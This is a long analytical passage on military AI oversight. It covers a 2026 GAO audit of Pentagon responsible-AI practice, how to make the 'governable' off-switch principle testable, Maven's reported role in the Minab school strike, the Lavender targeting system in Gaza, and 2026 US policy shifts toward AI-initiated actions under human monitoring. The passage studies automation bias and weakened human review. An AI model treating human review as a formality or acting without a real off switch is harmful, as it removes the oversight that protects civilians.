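This is a reason to limit where and when the automatic mode is on. Commanders could allow it only during a missile warning, or only for tracks outside the corridors that friendly aircraft use to fly home. The Defense Science Board recommended such corridors, and the British board thought that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered the Patriots' reach. No experiment has measured how much these limits help in combat, but the base-rate arithmetic is a good reason to expect that they would.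 If the automatic mode is on only where half the tracks are hostile, 99% of the alarms from the classifier in the example are real, and the operator's trust in it is mostly justified. The drawback is that an enemy who learns where the corridors are can send a missile down one of them.

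## The 2026 audit of ten Pentagon AI projects

Limits on a weapon's automatic mode protect people only if somebody turns them into requirements for the engineers who build it and orders for the crews who use it. The same is true of the Pentagon's general AI principles, which since 2020 have covered everything from office software to weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress dated 14 October 2026, examined how far the department had put those principles into practice, partly by surveying officials about ten projects.

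### Five principles, six tenets and 64 tasks

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers drawn largely from technology companies and universities, recommended five principles in 2019. The defense secretary adopted them in February 2020 with some changes to the wording. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* announced them, in substance, as follows:

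- Responsible: staff use appropriate levels of judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
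- Governable: engineers design the system to do its job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and staff can "disengage or deactivate" it if it behaves in unintended ways.

About a month later, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in the center's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles* that "creating the principles is the easy part." He expected implementing them to be harder.

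In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memo, Department of Defense (2021), and added six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice. Most concern how the department organises itself: oversight bodies with clear accountability, risk management throughout a product's life, a trained workforce, and cooperation with allies, industry and universities. Under "warfighter trust", the department is to provide training, and testing that includes real-time monitoring and feedback from users. Under "requirements validation", it is to include responsible AI in all applicable requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. Developers build to these, and testers judge the result against them.

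The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* followed in June 2022. It divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which succeeded Shanahan's centre that year, provides guidance, while the department's components (the armed services, agencies and commands) do most of the implementation. In November 2023 the CDAO published a voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of questions, checklists and software tools for project teams to use from the first idea through to monitoring in service.

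### Turning "governable" into a test

A tester cannot measure compliance with the governable principle as worded. The radar-hunting munition would need a requirement specifying who can stop it, how fast it must respond, what it does when an enemy jams the radio link, and where it goes, still armed, after breaking off an attack. The requirement might be that an operator can call off an attack until five seconds before impact, and that the munition breaks off within one second in at least 99% of attempts. After 30 seconds without a radio link, it would have to break off automatically and fly to an empty area that the crew chose before launch.

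The munition could fail any of these. To show with the usual 95% confidence that it obeys at least 99% of stop orders, the testers need about 300 orders in a row without a failure. They can send most of those orders to the flight computer on a bench and save the live flights for tests in jamming and bad weather.

The principle covers both detecting unintended behaviour and stopping it, and detection is harder to test. The two Patriot crews of 2003 could have aborted their missiles in flight, but neither did. So besides testing the abort button, testers should plant errors, for example by making the munition select a lorry as its target in 20 of 100 simulated attacks, and count how often operators notice in time to stop the attack.

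Software that recommends targets is easy to switch off, but the staff then have to work without it. If a headquarters has reassigned the analysts whom the software replaced, its commander may be reluctant to switch it off even when it is plainly making mistakes. Its earlier recommendations may also still be on other units' target lists. A useful requirement would therefore set a maximum time for the staff to return to manual work, and make them show in an exercise that they can find and withdraw everything a faulty version produced. To do that, they would need the records that the traceable principle calls for.

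The Defense Innovation Board had proposed "human or automated" disengagement. The Pentagon dropped those words, so each programme must decide whether a person, the software or both should be able to stop the system. Contractors may also not know what the Pentagon means by "governable". *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed replacing three of the five terms with ones from the US standards agency, so that "governable" would become "safe". This might help, because engineers have long experience of writing safety requirements. But "safe" doesn't by itself suggest an off switch, and a team could meet a safety target for normal use without building one.

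### The ten projects and the answers

The auditors chose ten components and asked each about one AI project, or "use case". Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, lists the components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to GAO, the department had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher.

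Officials answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025. EconoTimes gives these results:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance | All had taken at least one step to apply the tenet to the project |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance, or had begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
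| Requirements | Four said that none of the project's requirements were aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven said it would happen, three did not know |

Four of the ten project teams had identified no operational risks. They are probably a bigger worry than the six that had, unless their projects were harmless or had barely started. Any program that picks out targets carries operational risks, and a team that has identified them has done part of its job. News reports nevertheless treated the six projects with identified risks as bad news.

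The answers on requirements are the most serious, because principles reach the people who write the code through requirements. EconoTimes reports that the four officials could not point to a single requirement that was aligned with the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, describes the finding more mildly, as requirements that weren't aligned with the tenets.

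The three officials who didn't know about monitoring may have worked on projects with no plan for it, or may have assumed it was someone else's job. In either case, data drift in a machine-learning system could go unnoticed.

Some components also described practical obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the work on targeting presumably takes place. The Air Force reported that the data, algorithms and characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models weren't transparent. A programme office can't make such a system traceable unless the contract gives it access to that information.

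### Three people and a council that stopped meeting

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help with such problems. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for it, including one for an AI ethicist, but as of February 2026 only three were filled, or one person for every 126 reported use cases. The components are meant to do most of the work themselves, so the ratio isn't quite as bad as it looks, but officials told the auditors that they would do better with more access to people who knew the guidelines. The CDAO said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved it down a level, so that it reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

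The division also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where components are meant to share methods and settle problems. It held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the CDAO attributed the gap to other staff priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what other components did. As of April 2026, nearly four years after the pathway appeared, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete.

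GAO recommended that the CDAO address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter that defines its members' roles and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. More significantly, the department agreed to address a staffing shortage that its own officials expected to continue, and GAO's entry for the recommendations has no completion date.

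The Pentagon has a poor record of acting on GAO's earlier advice. In 2022 GAO recommended that the department define who does what in AI collaboration, and GAO (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its own AI workforce. GAO can't compel the department to act, but ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the auditors have now asked Congress to consider ordering it to act on both subjects.

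Neither new recommendation directly addresses the survey's worst answers. A charter and seven more staff could help a team write better requirements, but nobody has to write them for the four projects that lack them or find out who will monitor the three projects where that is unclear, some of which may be among the four. GAO could have recommended that every AI project have at least one testable requirement for each principle that applies to it, and a named person responsible for monitoring.

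### What ten answers can support

GAO called the survey nongeneralizable, meaning that nobody can use it to estimate how common these problems are across the department. The sample had one project from each component rather than a random selection, although some components presumably have many more projects than others. Even a random sample of ten would give a very imprecise estimate. If four of the ten lacked aligned requirements, the 95% confidence interval for all 378 projects would run from about 12% to 74%, or from 46 to 279 projects.

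The answers are also self-reports. Officials have a reason to present their projects as compliant, so an admission that no requirement was aligned is more believable than a promise that monitoring will happen. However, an office that wants more staff has some reason to report difficulties. The wording also makes the answers harder to interpret. A team that had never read the tenets might require a fast, well-tested off switch and still answer that its requirements were not aligned. Another might answer that its requirements were aligned because it had copied in a sentence saying that the system must follow the ethical principles, even though no tester could use that sentence.

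Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. A prototype may not have formal requirements yet, so the four projects' answers would be less alarming if all four were prototypes. A missing requirement is also easiest to add early in a project.

The timing limits what the audit can show about current policy. The officials answered the survey while the council was suspended or only just restarting, about five months before the "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 required the department to move faster. GAO updated its project descriptions through March 2026, but the survey can't show whether the strategy made compliance better or worse.

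The survey is still good evidence that, in at least four projects, the officials in charge could not connect the Pentagon's principles to anything the developers had to deliver, five years after the Pentagon adopted them. Even one such project is enough to show that the principles don't automatically become project requirements. An auditor could learn much more by reading the requirements, test plans and monitoring records of the same ten projects than by sending the questionnaire to a hundred more.

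### Can a memo bind a programme?

Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "not a department instruction". Instructions are part of the Pentagon's formal rules, which assign standing duties to named officials. Czyz described the tenets as something the department had signalled that people should implement.

Hicks was deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official, so the senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and heads of defence agencies to whom she addressed the memo could not properly ignore it. But a programme manager works several levels below them and answers for cost, schedule and written requirements. The manager has to explain why a munition lacks a tested off switch only if somebody made the switch a requirement, as they would a minimum range.

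The law firm Perkins Coie read the 2021 memo as a call to build the principles into the Pentagon's AI requirements and purchasing. The principles can bind a supplier only if they are written into its contract, because an internal memo places no obligations on outside companies. They have more force for autonomous weapons that need senior review, where approvers must verify compliance with them among other things, but software that recommends targets does not go through that check.

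An instruction could fill that gap. It might forbid any component to field a system that affects the use of force until testers have shown that operators can stop it and a named officer has taken charge of monitoring it. It would also stay in force after the official who signed it left, until a successor rewrote it. The department could limit the rule to uses where a mistake might kill someone, which would answer the objection that it would burden a program that sorts invoices with too much paperwork. A more serious objection is that an instruction needs people to enforce it. One that required only that AI be governable, with three people to check 378 projects, would probably achieve little more than the memo did.

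Memos can also change programmes when senior officials follow them up. The January 2026 strategy, issued a year after Hicks left office, was itself a memo. It came with deadlines and performance measures, and the defense secretary spoke about it repeatedly. It also required the CDAO to align the department's existing AI guidance with the new priorities.

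## AI-assisted targeting in Iran and Gaza

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the Pentagon's AI office in charge of the Maven Smart System, software that American commanders use to find targets and plan strikes. The office had three people working on responsible AI at the time. Commanders were already using Maven in the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked on 28 February. On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab.

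### How Maven proposes a target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in pictures from drones and satellites. Palantir, an American data company, makes the Maven Smart System, which combines these detections with other intelligence on a digital map. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for the system in May 2024 and raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Every regional command now uses the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

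Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs, from weather to troop positions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an investigation by Bloomberg reporters. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes how Maven uses these inputs to help staff identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Maven also works with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

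Analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers traditionally check each proposed target before a commander approves the strike. Maven processes the raw intelligence before these reviews, so its users see a place only after the software has combined the evidence about it.

Combining evidence doesn't make it independent. Suppose a database entry from years ago labels a building a naval headquarters. The software puts that label on the map, ranks the building as important because of it, and proposes a missile suited to headquarters buildings. An analyst then sees a label, a ranking and a proposed missile that agree, but all three come from the same old entry.

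Centcom, the American command for the Middle East, first publicly linked individual strikes to Maven's algorithms in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, quotes Centcom's chief technology officer as saying that the command used computer vision to identify possible threats. Pentagon data published that year put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Those figures predate the Iran war by at least two years and are weak evidence of how accurate the current version is.

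Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", a formal programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the memo also promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance. When the memo was issued, commanders had already been using the software against Iran for more than a week. Emelia Probasco of the research centre CSET told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it wasn't a program of record. She also thought it would not have grown so fast with more structure.

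### Why the rules for autonomous weapons don't cover it

The weapon at Minab was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a place its users have chosen, so it isn't autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. Maven can help people choose that place, though a person makes the final selection, and the directive doesn't cover systems that aren't themselves weapons. So neither the missile nor the software needs senior review, although together they do most of what an autonomous weapon does.

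There is a reasonable case for excluding software that informs commanders. The person who approves a strike is answerable for it under the law of war, and a directive that covered all such software would also cover weather forecasting. But the exclusion relies on a human decision without setting any standard for it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that lethal decisions increasingly happen in this software and proposes widening the definition of a weapon to include it.

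A change in how commanders use Maven could also bring it under the existing definition of an autonomous weapon. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the military began targeting directly from the platform, instead of using it to produce targets for people to review. If Maven could pass targets to a launcher that fired without a person's decision, the two together would arguably be an autonomous weapon, regardless of what the Pentagon called each part.

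Other rules do apply to Maven, including the law of war, the Pentagon's AI principles and its 2024 testing manual. But the manual excludes generative AI, so Claude, the newest part of the system, has the fewest specific rules.

### The school in Minab

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. The strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the first morning. Staff had begun sending pupils home because of the war, but many parents had not yet arrived.

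Iranian officials reported 168 deaths, but the local prosecutor later put the final toll at 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026) found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's names and itself reports at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. The counts differ slightly, but there is no serious doubt that the strike killed about 120 children.

There is also strong public evidence that the missiles were American. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. Verified videos and satellite images showed a precision strike on the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base next door. The US government has said that the explosion "correlated" with its strikes on the base, but it has not formally accepted responsibility.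 President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said, without offering evidence, that pictures of the missile fragments could be "AI generated".

The school building had once belonged to the base, which was used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security notes that satellite images show a wall separating the school from the base between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, the images also showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and was active on social media. Any competent check of recent public information would probably have found it.

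In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the finding isn't binding but could support later cases in international courts. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

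The legal standard matters because software changes what a commander can know. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual requires people to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets in good faith, using the information available at the time. A note in a forgotten database might not count as available, but it would be much harder to say that of a warning shown in the software the targeting staff were using.

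### What anonymous officials say went wrong

Most accounts of the cause come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They broadly agree that the intelligence was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target, a label from when the building was part of the base. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

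Outdated satellite images may not fully explain the strike on the school in Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a report that targeting staff used images about seven years old that didn't show the school. But commercial images from 2018 already showed the playground. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or someone failed to recognise the school in them.

The second claim is that commanders ignored warnings. In Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, three sources said databases had contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were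 part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation also blame reliance on AI. In a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, they said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why. Palantir's spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality.

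The claims about warnings and about AI don't fit together easily. If the targeting software displayed a warning and commanders overrode it, the failure was human. If staff believed Maven would warn them and it had no such function, they relied on a check that didn't exist. Both could be true if the warnings were in a different program from the one staff were watching, but nobody has said so publicly. More warnings would help in the second case but not in the first, where the Pentagon would need a rule against striking until someone had rechecked the intelligence.

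In March, some officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably an ordinary human mistake in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further, arguing that AI might have prevented the strike because it can search far more information than people can. A scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school. Militaries made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

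"Human error" and "reliance on AI" can both explain the same mistake. A person who skips a check because the software seems to have done it has made a human error, but might not have made it without the software. The Patriot crews showed this automation bias, as did the volunteers who changed their minds when a robot disagreed. To find out whether the same thing happened at Minab, an investigator would need to know what Maven displayed about the school, who looked at it, and what they believed the software had already checked.

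The fourth reported cause is a lack of staff. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that the Pentagon refilled "a handful" of Centcom's posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews, which include mapping the civilians and civilian buildings near a target, weren't compulsory but had become routine. Officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the error. It seems likely to have given the Pentagon a better chance than anything else it reportedly omitted, because the reviewers would have been looking for civilians rather than for the Revolutionary Guard.

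Anthropic could say even less than Palantir about the strike. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. His uncertainty is plausible, since a company whose model runs inside a classified network may not see what users ask it. It also means nobody can rely on the supplier to notice misuse or a fault.

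### An investigation without a published result

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April, which Centcom kept. By September, officials were saying the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

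The military also left out a step that usually follows a notable strike. Its bomb damage assessment has three stages, and the first two had indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources thought senior leaders were trying to limit the damage to themselves. A US official instead said that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years.

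Secrecy did practical as well as political harm. Sources told Cohen that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If the cause was a false belief about what Maven checks, those commanders needed to know immediately.

More than 120 Democratic members of the House asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Centcom had declined to answer a similar question from The Washington Post (2026). Officials have since said the site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. But the Pentagon has not confirmed this, and the public still can't tell whether the software raised the school's priority or passed on a choice people had already made.

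### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, Maven's best-known Israeli counterpart, reportedly recommended people as targets instead of places. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members, such as their phone use and contacts, and searched for people who resembled them.

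In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The main check was that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks.

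If 10% of the names on Lavender's list were wrong, it contained about 3,700 people who weren't militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so Lavender would have wrongly marked only about one non-militant in 600. As with the Patriot's radar tracks, a small error rate across a very large group produces many errors. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or just over 17 twelve-hour shifts.

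Checking that the target was male could reveal a mistake only if the system had marked a woman. It would miss most of the mistakes the officers described. They said the system sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who had a militant's name or old phone. Officers could also produce more names by lowering the score needed for a match, which would tend to make the list less accurate than the sample had been.

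A mistake could kill many people besides the one on the list. The officers said that another system signalled when a man on the list had entered his family home, and that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack, and said that analysts must independently examine each target. That would make Lavender an ordinary decision-support system, with the important checks coming later, but the officers claimed that those checks had become nominal.

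Later reporting supports parts of their account. The Guardian found that a colonel who headed an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence had described a machine-learning tool at a 2023 conference. The tool started from known members of a group and found others like them. The colonel said that the army had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the decisions. The colonel's description is hard to reconcile with a denial that any such system exists, though it doesn't show how the army used one after October 2023. In December 2024 the New York Times, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that Israel had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and then adopted an unproven, AI-based method of finding more on a vast scale. It also confirmed that officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

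The 10% error rate and the 20 seconds per target have weaker support because both rely on the officers' word. The 10% came from one early sample, and an officer's estimate of his own speed may not hold for the whole army. The 37,000 figure counts everyone the system marked, whether or not the army killed them. No outsider has seen the records that would settle these points.

### How many minutes does each target get?

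Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets in Iran, so any figure is an assumption. If each reviewer works one twelve-hour shift (720 minutes) and the staff approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the time per examination is 720*r* / 1,000*k* minutes, where *r* is the number of reviewers and *k* is the number of people who must examine each target.

| Reviewers (assumed) | One person examines each target | Three people examine each target |
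|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 20 | 14.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |

A single commander who approved every target without stopping for sleep, meals or meetings would have 86 seconds for each, with no extra time for difficult cases. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, who calls the time for review in such campaigns "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes as a result.

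The calculation applies only if the staff review targets on the day they strike them. Many of the first day's targets were buildings, which planners can examine in advance. If 50 reviewers had five days instead of one, each target would get three hours. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, so the shortage of time on 28 February can't by itself explain why nobody had corrected the entry. According to the investigators' accounts, the rush shortened the final stage, when someone might still have gone back to check.

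A decent check of 1,000 targets would not need an enormous staff. If it takes half an hour per target to find a recent image, search public maps and compare the place with a list of protected sites, the work comes to 500 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 42 people. At twelve hours a day, Centcom's original civilian-harm team of ten could have done it in a little over four days, while the one person left after the cuts would have needed about six weeks.

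### What a reviewer needs besides time

Even a reviewer with an hour for each target will approve a school as a target if every source on the screen shows the same outdated label. Reviewers need information that didn't come through the same database as the label. The American military has often prepared lists of protected places and watched the pattern of life around a target before attacking. Public sources can also help. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare targets with sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine.

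The reviewer also has to be able to stop the strike. If Cohen's sources are right, the warnings about old intelligence reached people who had the authority to ignore them and were under pressure to produce targets. A better rule would keep a target with an expired check off the list until someone had reviewed it again, and would require a commander who overrode this to sign for it and give a reason. The rule might need an exception for fast-moving targets, but not for a building that has stood for ten years.

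Without a record, nobody can tell whether reviewers are checking the proposed targets. The software could log what each reviewer opened, how long they spent, which warnings they saw and which targets they refused. If a headquarters refuses none of 1,000 proposed targets, its intelligence may be unusually good, or its staff may not be reviewing it. Inspectors could find out which by planting a few wrong targets in an exercise.

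Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody questioned, and AI that copies existing practice can repeat that error faster.

Under these conditions, the usual statement that a human decides is not enough. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged militaries not to base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations. The Minab strike may well have satisfied that rule, since the target reportedly went through the usual stages of assessment.

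Supporters of such software reply that it can give people more time to protect civilians. If it cuts the time needed to prepare each target from an hour to five minutes, staff save about 917 hours on 1,000 targets. The half-hour checks would use a little over half of that. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies.

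The software could do what this reply says, but the time it saves also lets a commander strike more targets with the same staff, or the same number with fewer staff. In the Iran campaign, the Pentagon reportedly cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes and ordered an overwhelming first day of strikes, having already reduced the staff who look for civilians. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and therefore don't get them. A defence ministry could ask for them in its contracts and limit how many targets one reviewer may approve in a shift, so that commanders can't use all the saved time for more strikes.

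## The 2026 rewriting of US policy

Seven weeks before the strike on the Minab school, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster and accept more risk in doing so, in a six-page strategy dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In April the military approved a new targeting doctrine. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. By early December no new version had appeared.

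### The "AI-first" strategy

Hegseth wanted every part of the department to become "AI-first", and chose seven projects to set the pace. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". Each project has a single leader, and its first users had six months to give an initial demonstration.

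The Department of War ranks its AI projects by speed and impact, and funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. "Mission impact" could include mistakes, but Hegseth didn't ask anyone to count them. Targeting software that proposed 1,000 targets a day, 30 of them wrong, might do very well on speed and use. Budget officials will also review the funding of any exercise that doesn't make meaningful use of AI. This gives commanders a reason to include it, and could discourage exercises in which a headquarters practises working without its software.

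The strategy's best-known line is that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system does and what its makers or users want. Hegseth didn't define the word or limit the claim to particular uses. Imperfect alignment might produce an awkward sentence in a translation program, but it could lead to an attack on a bus if the program assigns targets. The claim is plausible for translation, but whether it holds for targeting depends on how often errors happen and how much harm delay would do. The strategy estimates neither.

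Hegseth also wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. If each company released three models a year, a new one would arrive about every 15 days. The Pentagon's testing manual excludes generative AI, so testers would have to evaluate these models without the detailed procedures that exist for other kinds of AI.

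Testing also appears in a passage about "blockers", next to data sharing, contracting and hiring. Hegseth might have wanted to remove obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he considered some test rules obstacles. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Pentagon's research chief, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board can't waive operational testing of the largest programmes, because Congress has written it into law, but it can waive most of the rules specific to AI, which are only policy.

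It is unclear whether the board can also waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive lets only the deputy secretary waive that review, and only in cases of urgent military need. The strategy gives the board a general waiver power and makes no exception for the directive. A lawyer could argue that the directive still applies because it is more specific, or that the strategy overrides it because it is a later order from the secretary. Hegseth could have settled the question by adding a sentence to the strategy saying whether the board's power covers this review.

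The strategy's paragraph on "responsible AI", headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", covers ideological bias in models and the limits suppliers place on lawful military use. It omits the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The directive still applies those principles to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For other military AI, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to align existing guidance with the strategy.

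### The targeting doctrine

The doctrine that the military approved in April covers how American forces choose what to attack. It isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders know about it from Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the text and whose account NDTV carried in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg's reporters called this the most explicit sign yet that the Pentagon was focused on removing people from life-and-death decisions. The quoted passages are more tentative, since they concern what might happen or become necessary, but they do present the move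 from starting attacks to monitoring them as the expected course of events.

The risk depends on what "actions" means. Software that sends a drone to take a second look at a truck can do little harm, but software that starts a strike an operator may stop puts that operator in roughly the position of a Patriot crew in automatic mode. Doctrine guides how commanders plan and fight but doesn't approve weapons, so a weapon that worked this way in an attack would still need senior review under the 2023 directive. It would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the exemptions for those cover only defence.

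According to NDTV, the text also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix says that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas. The new edition adds material on reducing civilian harm. The edition came out weeks after Minab, but the Joint Staff attributed the changes to a process lasting several years, so the war with Iran may not have prompted them.

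The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them. The directive on autonomous weapons can't easily provide them either, because it excludes software that only recommends targets.

### Memorandum 11

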